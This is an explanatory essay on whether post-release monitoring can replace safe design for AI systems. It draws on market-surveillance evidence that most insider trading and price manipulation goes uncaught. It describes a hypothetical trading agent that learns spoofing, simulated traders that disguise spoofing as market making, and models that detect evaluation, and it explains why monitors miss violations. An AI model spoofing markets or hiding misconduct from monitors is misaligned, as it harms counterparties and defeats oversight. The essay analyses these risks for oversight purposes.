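# When monitoring after release cannot make up for an unsafe AI design

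## What monitoring and safe design each do, and why markets are the comparison

AI developers often know before release that a system sometimes does something harmful. Testers may have seen the behaviour once in several hundred runs, or customers may have encountered it in an earlier version. The developer can then redesign the system to make the harmful action impossible or at least harder, release the system unchanged and monitor it, or keep it off the market. Those who favour releasing and monitoring it argue that monitoring will reveal problems in time to stop them. The strength of that argument depends on how many of the harmful actions monitoring finds, how quickly it finds them, and how much of the damage anyone can still prevent by then.

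*Post-deployment monitoring* means any measurement of an AI system's behaviour or effects once it is in use, such as a weekly count of customer complaints. The term *runtime monitor* is narrower and means software, often another AI model, that inspects a system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions while it runs or soon after. A *design-time limit* is a restriction that the developer builds in before release and that makes a harmful action impossible or harder, such as a withheld permission or a hard cap on the sums the system can move. A *gate* is a design-time limit that checks each action before it takes effect and can reject it.

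### A trading agent with a known flaw

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that buys and sells shares for a broker's customers. *TradeTrap* (2025), a study that stress-tests such agents, divides them into four parts: one gathers prices and news, one uses them to plan trades, one tracks positions and orders, and one carries out the trades through external tools. Such products already exist. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), which measures the safeguards around agents that trade options, cites a support page from the US broker Robinhood titled "Trading with your agent". By July 2026, lawmakers were questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, about the safety of such tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

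Suppose also that in a small share of test runs the agent places large orders to buy a stock, waits for the apparent demand to raise the price, sells shares it already holds, and cancels the buy orders before anyone can fill them. This is called spoofing, and an agent can learn it without being told to cheat. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trader used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) only to maximise profit. It discovered spoofing by itself, provided it could place and cancel limit orders (orders to trade at a stated price or better). In another simulation, a model that generated orders learned both to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making, which is the business of quoting prices to buyers and sellers at once. Neither result shows how often commercial agents spoof, but both make the flaw realistic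 enough to plan for.

Post-deployment monitoring of this agent would include a log of every order, customer complaints, and perhaps a monthly comparison of its cancellations with those of human traders. A runtime monitor might be a second model that reads the agent's plans and orders within seconds and flags suspicious ones. As a design-time limit, the developer could withhold permission to cancel orders, which would remove the usual means of spoofing. This would also restrict legitimate trading, since honest traders cancel orders too, for instance when news arrives. A cap on the size of open orders would restrict legitimate trading less but would still allow small-scale spoofing. A gate could check each order before it reached the exchange and reject, say, a large purchase while the agent was trying to sell the same stock. The developer could also use retraining. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) summarises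 work by Byrd, who trained a trader that discovers spoofing and a recogniser that discourages it.

Brokers already run simpler gates. Alpaca, whose customers can trade through software, rejects "uncovered" option orders, according to the documentation that *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* cites. An order is uncovered when a customer tries to sell an option without the shares or cash in their account to honour it. Selling an uncovered call option, which gives the buyer the right to purchase a share at a fixed price, exposes the seller to unlimited loss. Alpaca's rule blocks the order whatever the agent's reasoning.

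The same detection software can serve as a gate, if orders wait for its verdict, or as a monitor, if they don't. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of attacks on academic trading agents, treats the harm from a manipulated trade as irreversible because an executed order settles before any human reviews it. If a monitor flags the trade a second later, the other party is still left with a bad price. The monitor may still prevent the next trade, which helps a lot if the agent would have repeated the trade a thousand times, but very little if the first trade was by far the largest.

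### Why anyone needs monitoring at all

Even where a gate can stop harm before it happens, monitoring is still needed, because nobody can write a limit for a harm that nobody has foreseen, and tests before release cannot reproduce real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that most tests take place in controlled settings, that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated.

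Simulated markets illustrate the difficulty. ReguSim, a test environment that *TradeGauntlet* discusses, takes its prices from outside the simulation and executes every accepted order in full. Spoofing, which uses fake orders to move prices, therefore earns nothing there, even if it would be profitable on a live exchange. *TradeGauntlet* instead uses Nasdaq data to estimate how the market responds to orders. It compares controls order by order, on matched price paths, against several kinds of trader, including language models. Its simulated order book does not reproduce the known statistical regularities of real markets, so the study also replays real price histories. It has no outside labels showing which trading was manipulative.

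A developer who tested the agent this thoroughly would still learn things from its first month with real customers that could improve the next version, so any sensible release should include monitoring. But the argument from unforeseen harms doesn't help much with the harder question of whether monitoring can replace a redesign when the developer already knows about the flaw.

### Market abuse and the people who watch for it

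Financial markets have lived with known forms of misconduct for decades and have relied heavily on surveillance to control them.

The SEC's investor guide *Insider Trading* says that illegal *insider trading* generally means buying or selling a security, in breach of a duty of trust, on the basis of important nonpublic information. Examples include an executive who buys shares before the company announces a merger, a friend who trades on the executive's tip, and an employee of the printing firm who reads the documents early and trades on them. The trade can look ordinary because the offence depends on what the trader knew.

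*Closing-price manipulation* is aggressive buying or selling at the end of the trading day to push the day's last price up or down. It pays because many other sums depend on that price. *Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2014) lists several kinds of manipulators, including fund managers, whose measured performance and often pay depend on closing prices; traders with positions in derivatives; and brokers who want their execution of orders to look better than it was.

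US law defines *spoofing* as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. This wording appears in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2011), a proposed order from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. In its final guidance of May 2013, the CFTC excluded accidental and even reckless conduct, as well as good-faith cancellations, such as canceling the rest of a partly filled order. It added that a partial fill does not automatically clear a trader, and that a single instance can break the law. To judge intent, the agency looks at the market context and the trader's pattern of activity. It is unclear whose intent counts when the trading agent places the orders, but the people who trade against it lose the same money either way.

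Exchanges, brokers and regulators all watch for these abuses. This work is called *market surveillance*, though in EU product law the term refers to policing goods on sale. *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the EU's market abuse regulation, requires trading venues and brokers to run systems that detect suspicious orders and to report them to the authorities without delay. For venues, this duty also covers orders that a trader has changed or cancelled, which is where spoofing would show.

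The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that oversees about 3,300 brokerage firms under SEC supervision, does much of the market monitoring in the United States. *Statement of Bryan Smith* (Smith, 2026), testimony to Congress from FINRA's head of complex investigations, describes surveillance across the stock, options and bond markets. FINRA's authority is mostly limited to its member firms, so it refers suspected fraud by outsiders to other regulators and law enforcement. Member firms must also monitor trading themselves. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) sets out rules that require each firm to review trades for its own accounts and those of its staff for signs of insider trading and manipulation, and to promptly investigate any suspect trade. The report also suggests that firms developing AI agents consider how to track what an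 agent does and how to restrict what it can do.

### From violation to prevented harm

Surveillance helps only if a violation leaves a signal in some record, the signal triggers an alert, someone investigates the alert, and the investigation leads to a response in time to prevent harm.

When the trading agent spoofs, the signal is a run of large buy orders that are cancelled just after a sale. If the agent places the buy orders through one broker and sells through another, neither broker's records show the whole pattern. The pattern triggers an alert only if it crosses a preset threshold. FINRA reports finding firms with thresholds too low or too high to identify meaningful activity, and firms that failed to review their alerts on time. After an alert, an investigator must distinguish the spoof from a legitimate cancellation. The response might be a warning, a suspended account or a repair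 to the agent, and how much harm it prevents depends on how much more trading the agent would otherwise have done. The time between a violation and its discovery is called the *detection delay*.

Some cases are found without an alert, when a market participant complains or when investigators go through the records of a trader they have already caught. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš call this *indirect detection*. Their sample of prosecuted manipulation includes days on which the closing price stayed flat or even fell, because the manipulator had failed or had only softened a drop. Alert systems use price and volume, and on those days there was little in the price for them to detect.

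*Recall* is the share of violations that a monitor flags, counting only those it observes. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are violations. When violations are very rare, most alerts can be false even if the false alarm rate is low.

The *catch rate* is the share of all violations that someone finds and acts on. In the market studies, it is the share that authorities detect and prosecute. A monitor can have high recall inside a system with a low catch rate, because recall excludes violations that never reach the monitor and doesn't measure whether anyone acts on its alerts. A high catch rate also doesn't mean that violations are caught quickly, since a prosecution three years later still counts. A release decision depends on the *residual harm*, which is the harm a developer should still expect with design-time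 limits and monitoring in place.

### Why markets are informative

Financial markets offer monitoring close to the best conditions it could have. Trading leaves detailed electronic records, which in the United States feed a shared database of orders and trades, the Consolidated Audit Trail. In May 2025, as the database was coming under new scrutiny, the trade publication FTF News described it as a key tool against manipulation. According to FINRA's *Technology* page, the organisation runs as many as 600 billion transactions a day through hundreds of surveillance algorithms and patterns. The law also requires brokers and exchanges to cooperate with those who monitor trading, and it allows authorities to prosecute.

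Market regulators also have money and experience. Patel and Putniņš (2021) report in *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* that the SEC had about 1,300 enforcement staff in 2020 and spent $550 million investigating and prosecuting insider trading. FINRA traces its history back 85 years and made more than 450 referrals about potential insider trading in 2023 alone, according to its home page, *A vibrant market is at its best when it works for everyone*. Yet FINRA's Smith told Congress that helping firms comply from the start can often protect investors better than dealing with problems afterwards.

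Markets are most useful as a comparison because economists have tried to estimate the violations that surveillance missed. A monitoring programme can ordinarily count only the violations it finds, so a low count may mean either few violations or poor detection. *Detection-controlled estimation* is a statistical method that models violation and detection together to estimate the number of undetected violations. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš applied it to the manipulation of closing prices, and Patel and Putniņš (2021), in the working paper behind their article, applied it to insider trading. Both pairs concluded that most violations are never prosecuted. If surveillance with these records, powers and budgets misses that much, a developer who plans to rely on monitoring should explain why it would do better.

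Such an account may exist, because a developer can inspect an AI system's reasoning, alter the system and switch it off, and a regulator can do none of these to a trader. But other differences make monitoring less effective for AI. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose, and thousands of copies can repeat one mistake before anyone reads the first alert. The market figures therefore do not apply directly to AI.

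## How much insider trading and manipulation market surveillance catches

The SEC prosecutes about 50 insider trading cases a year, according to *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?*. Some regulators have described undetected insider trading as negligible, while Preet Bharara, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, called insider trading "rampant". To estimate the number of violations from the number of prosecutions, an economist needs to know how often authorities prosecute violators, which is also unobserved.

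### Estimating the violations nobody found

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš illustrate their solution with a hypothetical population of 100 people, half with high IQ and half with low. Each half contains 10 manipulators, so the true total is 20. The manipulators are less risk-averse than everyone else. Authorities catch 9 of the 10 manipulators with low IQ but only 1 of the 10 with high IQ, who hide their manipulation better.

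Manipulators make up 20% of both the low-IQ group and the high-IQ group, but authorities prosecuted 18% of the low-IQ group and only 2% of the high-IQ group. Someone who looked only at the prosecutions would count 10 manipulators instead of 20 and wrongly conclude that low IQ makes people manipulate markets.

Suppose an investigator knows that IQ affects only the chance of getting caught, and that attitude to risk affects only the chance of manipulating. Authorities catch a larger share of manipulators in the low-IQ group, so the investigator starts there. Ten people in it have low risk aversion and nine people in it were prosecuted, which suggests that 90% of people with low risk aversion manipulate. The high-IQ group also has ten people with low risk aversion, so it should contain about nine manipulators, even though authorities caught only one. The corrected total is 18, which is still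 two short because the investigator missed one manipulator in the low-IQ group and repeated that error in the high-IQ group.

The arithmetic works well in this example because authorities catch nearly everybody in one of the groups. If they had caught only 3 of the 10 low-IQ manipulators, the same steps would give a total of 6, which is hardly better than counting prosecutions. Detection-controlled estimation improves on this by estimating two things together. It uses cases where authorities would probably catch a violation to estimate who commits violations, and cases that were probably violations to estimate what makes authorities catch them. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed the method around 1990 and applied it to safety violations at nuclear power plants and to tax evasion before anyone used it on markets.

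### The two equations

For a single merger announcement, *V* is the probability that somebody traded illegally before it, and *D* is the probability that authorities detect and prosecute the trading if it happened. Each is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a weighted sum of measured characteristics into a probability between 0 and 1. These characteristics might include how easily the stock trades for *V* and the regulator's budget for *D*.

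A prosecution requires both a violation and its detection, so its probability is *V* × *D*. The absence of a prosecution means either that nobody broke the law or that somebody did and got away with it, and the probability of that is 1 − *V* × *D*. (The model assumes that authorities never prosecute insider trading that did not happen.) Adding up over all announcements gives the log-likelihood:

log *L* = Σ log(*V* × *D*) over the announcements with a prosecution + Σ log(1 − *V* × *D*) over all the others

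A computer then searches for the weights that make this sum as large as possible.

*V* and *D* appear only as a product, so different pairs of values can fit the data equally well. If 3% of mergers lead to a prosecution, insiders may trade before 20% of mergers and face a 15% chance of prosecution, or trade before 3% and face certain prosecution. To separate *V* from *D*, the economist needs at least one variable that affects only one of them.

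Some candidates are events that happen after the insider has decided to trade. An insider makes that decision before anyone knows how the stock's price and volume will move on the last day before the merger announcement. An unusual jump on that day may attract investigators, but it comes too late to influence the decision. So if mergers with a jump lead to prosecution three times as often as otherwise similar mergers without one, the whole difference comes from *D*. Because no probability can exceed 100%, authorities must then be catching at most a third of the violations in mergers without a jump.

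That reasoning gives a ratio and an upper limit, but not a level. Unless some group of cases is so conspicuous that authorities catch nearly all of them, the level depends partly on the assumed S-shape. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) explicitly acknowledges this limitation. SEC enforcement releases cover only 0.5% of its sample, and its data alone can only bound how common misconduct is, so any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about surveillance. Under the assumptions it tried, the estimated prevalence stayed below 15%, which is consistent with anything from a modest problem to a very large one.

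The timing argument is also open to doubt, because an insider's own purchases push up price and volume, making unusual trading more common where a violation took place. A model that assumes unusual trading affects only detection may count extra violations as better detection. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš had the same problem with closing prices. They re-estimated their model with unusual price movement included among the causes of manipulation and got similar results, which is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter for insider trading.

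### Insider trading before mergers and earnings announcements

Patel and Putniņš collected prosecuted US insider trading cases by hand from SEC and Justice Department filings between 2000 and 2017. They kept the 453 cases that concerned mergers or quarterly earnings, the subjects of about 70% of all prosecutions. The announcements date from 1996 to 2016. They then added every other merger and earnings announcement by listed US companies for which they had data, and fitted the model separately to each type of announcement. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last row is the prosecuted share divided by *V*.

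| | Mergers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 6,712 | 162,677 |
| With prosecuted insider trading | 365 (5.44%) | 88 (0.05%) |
| Estimated share with insider trading (*V*) | 19.76% (16.17–22.84) | 5.07% (3.12–8.90) |
| Estimated catch rate (*D*) | 13.75% (12.02–15.78) | 14.26% (11.10–16.63) |
| Prosecuted share divided by *V* | 27.5% | 1.1% |

By these estimates, someone traded illegally before one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements, and authorities prosecuted about one case in seven. Each announcement counts as one case, however many people traded illegally before it, and counts as caught if authorities prosecuted any of them. A particular insider's chance of being prosecuted could therefore be lower than *D*.

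*D* also changed a lot over the period. For mergers, it rose from 5% in 1996 to 30% in 2007, then fell to about 10% during the financial crisis. For earnings announcements, it was below 3% until 2002, about 15% from 2003 to 2009, and about 35% from 2010 to 2016. The increases coincided with bigger enforcement budgets and, after 2010, with rewards for whistleblowers. The later figures, roughly one in three, are a better guide to what a well-funded modern programme can do than the average over two decades. But Patel and Putniņš fitted one model to the whole period and then put in each year's budgets, trading patterns and other variables, rather than estimating each year separately. The rise in *D* is therefore only as reliable as the weights the model gives to those variables.

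### One case in seven or one in four

The last row of the table doesn't agree with the row above it. If insiders traded before 19.76% of mergers and authorities prosecuted trading before 5.44%, the authorities caught more than one case in four, but the estimated *D* implies one in seven. The paper's claim that there is "at least four times" more insider trading than prosecutions comes from the raw count, while its detection rate of about 15% comes from the model.

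Averaging explains part of the gap. The 13.75% is an average over all 6,712 mergers, including the large majority in which, by the paper's estimate, nobody traded illegally. A catch rate should average only over the mergers where somebody did. Suppose that in half of all mergers the chance of a violation (*V*) is 10% and the chance of catching it (*D*) is 5%, and in the other half *V* is 30% and *D* is 25%. The average *D* is 15%. Violations occur in 20% of mergers and prosecutions follow 4%, so the authorities catch one violation in five. This catch rate is higher than the average *D* because violations are more common in the mergers where detection is better.

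Something like this seems to have happened over time, since *V* and *D* for mergers both rose steeply between 1996 and 2007. With company size, they moved in opposite directions, as larger targets had less insider trading and more detection. Patel and Putniņš's model predicts prosecutions in 3% to 4% of mergers, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 2.7%. The higher figure is consistent with a net effect in the expected direction, and it would raise the catch rate to between 15% and 20%.

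The rest of the gap arises because the model predicts prosecutions in 3% to 4% of mergers, when the true figure is 5.44%. Patel and Putniņš regard these figures as close. They are close enough to show that the estimates aren't absurd, but the difference matters a good deal for the catch rate. Accounting for all 365 prosecutions would require a catch rate of 27.5% if *V* stays at 19.76%, or insider trading before about 40% of mergers if *D* stays at 13.75%. The shortfall could come from an underestimate of either rate.

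Patel and Putniņš's sampling method can't explain why their model predicts too few prosecutions for mergers. To keep the computing manageable, they refitted the model 1,000 times on smaller samples in which prosecuted cases made up 10% of the announcements, while the real share is 5.44% for mergers and 0.05% for earnings. Researchers who oversample rare events in this way commonly reweight the data afterwards, as Comerton-Forde and Putniņš did, but the likelihood printed in the appendix of the insider trading paper contains no weights. Without them, oversampling would make the model predict too many prosecutions.

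It might well explain the earnings announcements. For these, *V* × *D* is 0.72%, about thirteen times the actual rate of prosecution. Patel and Putniņš call the two rates close because both are below 1%, but the model's figure corresponds to nearly 1,200 prosecutions, and there were 88. If *V* is right, authorities caught about one case in ninety. If *D* is right, insiders traded before fewer than one announcement in 200, rather than one in twenty. The earnings results therefore deserve much less weight than the merger results.

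The confidence intervals don't capture this kind of uncertainty, because they assume the model's form is correct. Changing the variables reveals some of it. When Patel and Putniņš re-estimated the merger model with eight alternative sets of definitions, the interval for *D* ran from 11.73% to 34.56%, which includes one in four.

Patel and Putniņš also checked the estimates against evidence that the model had not used to calculate *V*. The SEC tended to open more informal inquiries in years when estimated insider trading was higher, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.3. A second test compared trading before announcements that the model rated as likely or unlikely to involve insiders. For earnings, abnormal trading in the five days before the news was $23 million in the likely group and $6 million in the unlikely group, as expected. For mergers, the pattern was reversed. Prices rose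 by 2.79% before the likely deals and by 4.59% before the unlikely ones, and abnormal trading volume was also larger in the unlikely group. Patel and Putniņš suggest that insiders prefer smaller targets, where less money changes hands. That could explain the lower volume, but it accounts less well for the smaller price rise.

On average over two decades, US authorities probably prosecuted between one in seven and one in four cases of insider trading involving mergers.

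### Manipulated closing prices

The estimates for manipulation are far lower. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš searched litigation records from 1997 to 2009 for closing-price manipulation on four US and Canadian exchanges. Their final sample had 184 prosecuted instances, each being one stock on one day, which they compared with about 1.25 million other stock-days from the same exchanges and periods. One version of the model has separate equations for alerts and for indirect detection, while a simpler version has a single detection equation, like the one for insider trading.

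The two versions estimate that manipulators distorted 1.14% and 1.08% of closing prices. Authorities prosecuted manipulation of about 0.004% of closing prices. For every instance prosecuted, an estimated 308 to 326 went undetected or unprosecuted. Authorities therefore prosecuted about 0.3% of instances, though the rate differed widely between exchanges.

This estimate is one of the most fragile in the literature because the 184 instances behind it come from only eight legal cases, involving 31 stocks. In one case, fund managers at the Canadian firm RT Capital inflated several stocks at the ends of reporting periods. In another, brokers and a chief executive wanted, among other things, to avoid margin calls (demands from a lender for more collateral). The model's information about manipulators comes entirely from these eight cases. If unprosecuted manipulators behave differently, the estimate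 could be far too high or far too low, and the study gives no confidence interval.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš recalculated the statistical significance of their results to allow for dependence between instances from the same legal case, and most of the variables remained significant. They also removed each of the eight legal cases in turn, refitted the model on the other seven, and tested whether it could identify the prosecuted stock-days in the omitted case. Given one prosecuted and one ordinary stock-day, the model ranked the prosecuted one higher about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the eight cases have something in common. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 1.1%, because the test measures how well the model predicts prosecuted manipulation, which depends on *V* × *D*, and a model could predict that product well while splitting it wrongly between *V* and *D*.

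The share of manipulation schemes that authorities eventually stop could be many times higher than the 0.3% catch rate for instances, because one scheme can include many instances. A fund manager who props up one stock at the close every day for a month commits about twenty, and the eight cases average 23 each. Prosecutors might charge only the days they can prove. The count of instances matters more for the people who traded at the false prices, but a developer deciding whether a faulty trading agent would be noticed at all should care more about the count of schemes.

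### Violations that authorities find but do not prosecute

Both studies treat detection and prosecution as a single step, because almost no observable variable affects only one of them. A recorded phone call affects the prosecution, for example, but no database lists who was recorded. The catch rates are therefore lower limits on detection. If an authority spots a manipulator but decides it can't prove intent and issues a warning, the studies count the case as missed.

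Detected cases that are never prosecuted seem to be common. Regulators told Comerton-Forde and Putniņš that a significant part of the manipulation they detect never leads to prosecution. Patel and Putniņš count between 776 and 980 informal inquiries in each year after 2003, which they treat as suspected insider trading that was not prosecuted, against about 50 prosecutions a year. If even a fifth of those inquiries involved real violations, authorities would have found about four times as many cases as they prosecuted. Nobody knows the true fraction, and some of the inquiries surely cleared the trader.

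The number of prosecutions can also change when surveillance doesn't. Subrahmanyam (2016), in *Detecting Illegal Insider Trading*, describes the ruling in *United States v. Newman* as a setback that would make rogue trading harder to pursue. Such a ruling reduces the number of cases without making alerts less accurate. Some conduct hardly enters the records. Enriques, Lee and Romano (2025), in *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation*, discuss "shadow trading", in which insiders use what they know about their own firm to trade the shares of another. They argue that it does the same damage as ordinary insider trading, but that regulators in Europe, the UK and the United States pursue only the ordinary kind aggressively. Detection-controlled estimation can in principle account for types of violation that authorities neglect, but only if the violators resemble the ones they prosecute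 and the data link the trades to the announcement.

An AI developer can retrain or withdraw a trading agent on mere suspicion, without proof that would satisfy a court. A fair comparison would therefore use the share of violations that market authorities *noticed*, which is higher than the published catch rates by an unknown amount. The published rates are the right comparison when the developer also needs strong evidence before it acts, for instance because withdrawing the product would cost it a lot of money.

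### Two estimates that do not rely on the same model

Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam looked for insider trading in the options market, where a small stake can earn a large profit. Merger plans are supposed to be secret, so options trading in the 30 days before an announcement should look normal. Breslow (2014), in *Study*, an article for the PBS programme Frontline, reports that as many as 25% of the 1,859 deals they examined, from 1996 to 2012, showed signs of insider trading. The SEC took legal action over fewer than 5% of the deals. These figures suggest that it pursued fewer than one in five suspicious deals, which is near the range for mergers in general.

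The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. Augustin and his colleagues needed no assumption about how authorities detect violations, but they had to treat unusual trading as a sign of guilt. As Patel and Putniņš point out, the 25% could be too high, because rumours and good guesses can produce the same pattern, or too low, because the method misses insiders who bought only shares.

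Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud normal scrutiny misses. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, about a fifth of all listed US companies had to find new auditors. From late 2001 to the end of 2003, those auditors, along with regulators, investors and journalists, examined Andersen's former clients much more closely than other companies. *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* (2023), a University of Toronto summary of the research, reports that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies between 1998 and 2000, but that the closer examination uncovered three times as much fraud among them as was found elsewhere.

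If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, normal scrutiny found at most a third of it. Normal scrutiny exposes misconduct in about 3% of companies a year, so the estimated true share is at least 10%. These figures are limits because even the closer examination probably missed some fraud. The estimate covers financial misreporting, which is a different offence from insider trading, and it counts fraud as detected if it was prosecuted, if auditors exposed it, or if the company had to restate its accounts. This broader definition may be one reason why the catch rate is higher than the average for insider trading.

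The Andersen study relies on far fewer assumptions than a model that infers *V* and *D* from prosecutions alone. An AI developer could deliberately copy and improve on its design, which regulators rarely get to do with traders. The developer of the trading agent could pick customer accounts at random and pay people to review every order in them. The difference between what they found and what routine monitoring had found in the same accounts would be a direct estimate of what monitoring misses.

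### Newer evidence from companies and prediction markets

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has found new signs of undetected insider trading, but no new catch rate to compare with older estimates. Alpha Architect's *Insider trading by executives below the top* summarises a 2026 study by Hans Hvide and Kasper Meisner Nielsen of managers below the top executives who have access to valuable information. When these managers bought their employer's stock, they beat the expected return by roughly 0.7% to 1% over one month and about 2.5% over six months. These returns suggest that some of the managers traded on inside information, but are not enough to show how many did.

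Most newer work concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10%. Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, records its trades on a blockchain, so researchers can examine every account, or "wallet", although they usually can't tell who owns it.

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six newly created wallets that made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran in the hours before the attack of February 28, 2026. To find out how common such bets are, they screened trading on more than 93,000 Polymarket markets over two years. They scored wallet-market pairs on the bet's size relative to other traders' bets and to the same trader's usual bets, its profit, its timing, and how strongly the trader favoured one side. The screen flagged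 210,718 pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million in anomalous profit.

Mitts and Ofir consider $143 million a lower bound because the screen excludes sales and positions under $500. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence or see whether a winning bet was a hedge against another position. The number of flags is also an unreliable count of insiders, partly because profit is one of the signals, so the screen is more likely to flag winning bets. The study covers nearly 50,000 wallets, and the flags average more than four per wallet, which is a lot if an insider typically knows about one event.

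Stricter screens give much smaller numbers. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who tested the trading history of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950, or about one in 900, as candidates for trading on non-public information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less, and picked out 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. An earlier report by the group, cited in its *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, found that more than half of the long-shot bets in military and defence markets succeed. If the prices were accurate, at most about 35% should, so some traders in these markets evidently know more than the prices reflect.

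Enforcement against insider trading on prediction markets has only begun. The first US federal indictment came on April 23, 2026, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). Prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about the US operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on thirteen trades. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026).

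Dividing those dozens by the 1,950 candidate accounts, or by the 210,718 flags, would give a catch rate that means very little. One person can own many wallets, a referral isn't a prosecution, and nobody has checked how many of the flagged traders had inside information. It is also unclear how many of those who had it broke the law. Mitts and Ofir explain that most contracts on political and military events are probably not securities, so the usual US rules against insider trading don't apply to them, and commodities rules leave more room for trading on lawfully obtained information.

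## Why market surveillance misses most violations

According to Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, exchanges and regulators set their alert thresholds differently, but all their automated systems look for unusual prices and volumes. An illegal trade raises no alert if prices and volumes still look normal.

### Manipulation on quiet days

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used their model to rank stock-days by the probability that someone had manipulated the closing price. On the 1% of stock-days where manipulation was most likely, the average chance that an alert would expose it was 0.06%, compared with 4.5% on all other stock-days. The chance of indirect detection was 0.00002% on the high-risk days and 5.6% on the rest. Trading at the close on the high-risk days did not differ significantly from trading at the close on other days.

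Comerton-Forde and Putniņš conclude that manipulators act when they are least likely to be caught. That is plausible, but the ranking and the detection rates come from the same model, and its description of manipulators is based on only eight legal cases. Part of the gap may also come from weak enforcement rather than quiet trading. In the model, a smaller regulatory budget makes manipulation more likely and detection less likely, so poorly policed periods would tend to rank as high-risk regardless of how manipulators tried to hide.

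Manipulators can avoid detection simply by trading less aggressively. In an example from Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, a manipulator can move a price by 4% with aggressive trading or 2% with moderate trading, and chooses moderate trading because someone is watching. If the alert threshold were 3%, surveillance would halve the distortion but would not detect the manipulation. The exchange could lower the threshold to 1.5%, but honest trading would then trigger more false alarms.

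Manipulators also avoid the most heavily traded stocks, whose prices are hard to move, and the least traded ones, where there is little to gain. They prefer companies that few analysts follow. There, other investors struggle to tell whether an aggressive buyer has real information or is only pushing up the price, and a surveillance analyst looking at the same orders has much the same difficulty. Manipulators also seem to avoid stocks with volatile prices. A 20% increase in a stock's own volatility is associated with a 9% lower probability of manipulation, perhaps because volatile stocks set off more alerts or because the price is more likely to move against the manipulator.

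### Insiders who trade something else

An insider needs to buy without moving the price, so a heavily traded instrument works best. One option is an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which holds a basket of stocks and is itself traded on an exchange. Someone who knows that a company is about to receive a takeover bid can buy an ETF that holds the company's stock. This is a form of shadow trading, which regulators rarely pursue.

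*Using ETFs to conceal insider trading* (Eglīte, Štaermans and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to show why such a purchase barely affects prices. Suppose investors trade $1 million of an ETF and $100 million of the stocks it holds. An insider who buys another $1 million of the ETF doubles its volume, but the purchase equals only 1% of the trading in the underlying stocks. Other traders profit from any gap between the ETF's price and the value of its stocks, and their trades close the gap. An alert for price jumps would therefore miss the purchase. An alert on the ETF's volume might catch it if someone connected the ETF with the takeover.

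To find out how often this happens, Eglīte and colleagues selected 341 US takeovers from 2009 to 2021 that had no preceding rumours and offered insiders an especially large profit. For each one, they took up to ten large ETFs from the target's industry and compared average daily volume in the five days before the announcement with volume two to six weeks before it. They compared each result with 1,000 randomly drawn observations, since some ETFs will have a busy week by chance. They found significant signs of shadow trading in 3–6% of the ETFs, with the suspected trades worth at least $212 million a year.

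Some of these trades may have been good guesses, as in the options market. The study also had no data on the ETFs' holdings, so it inferred each ETF's link to the target from company size and how closely the two prices moved together. On the other hand, the estimate covers only takeovers, and insiders can use ETFs to trade on other news.

Signs of shadow trading became more common after 2013, as ETFs grew and became easier to trade, but largely disappeared in the last two years of the data. Eglīte and colleagues link the disappearance to growing attention from regulators. But the SEC brought its first shadow trading case only in August 2021, a few months before the data end, so it can't explain much of the decline. The earlier rise also doesn't show that surveillance of ordinary shares drove insiders into ETFs, because easier trading would have attracted them anyway.

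That first case involved a rival company's options rather than an ETF. In 2016, an employee of the drug company Medivation learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. The employee bought options on Incyte, a drug company of similar size, and made $107,066 when Incyte's stock rose 8% on the news. Surveillance of Medivation's shares, however sensitive, could not have revealed the trade.

*Real Insider Trading* (Perino, 2020) describes a previously undisclosed SEC analysis of its own surveillance. The SEC found that its techniques were good enough to identify opportunistic trades, such as an employee's purchase before a merger, but sometimes missed coordinated trading by sophisticated professionals. It has since changed some of those techniques. If the weakness persists, professionals will be underrepresented among the people prosecuted.

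### From reports to cases

FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Over the year, it referred 1,729 cases, or about seven per trading day, of potential fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

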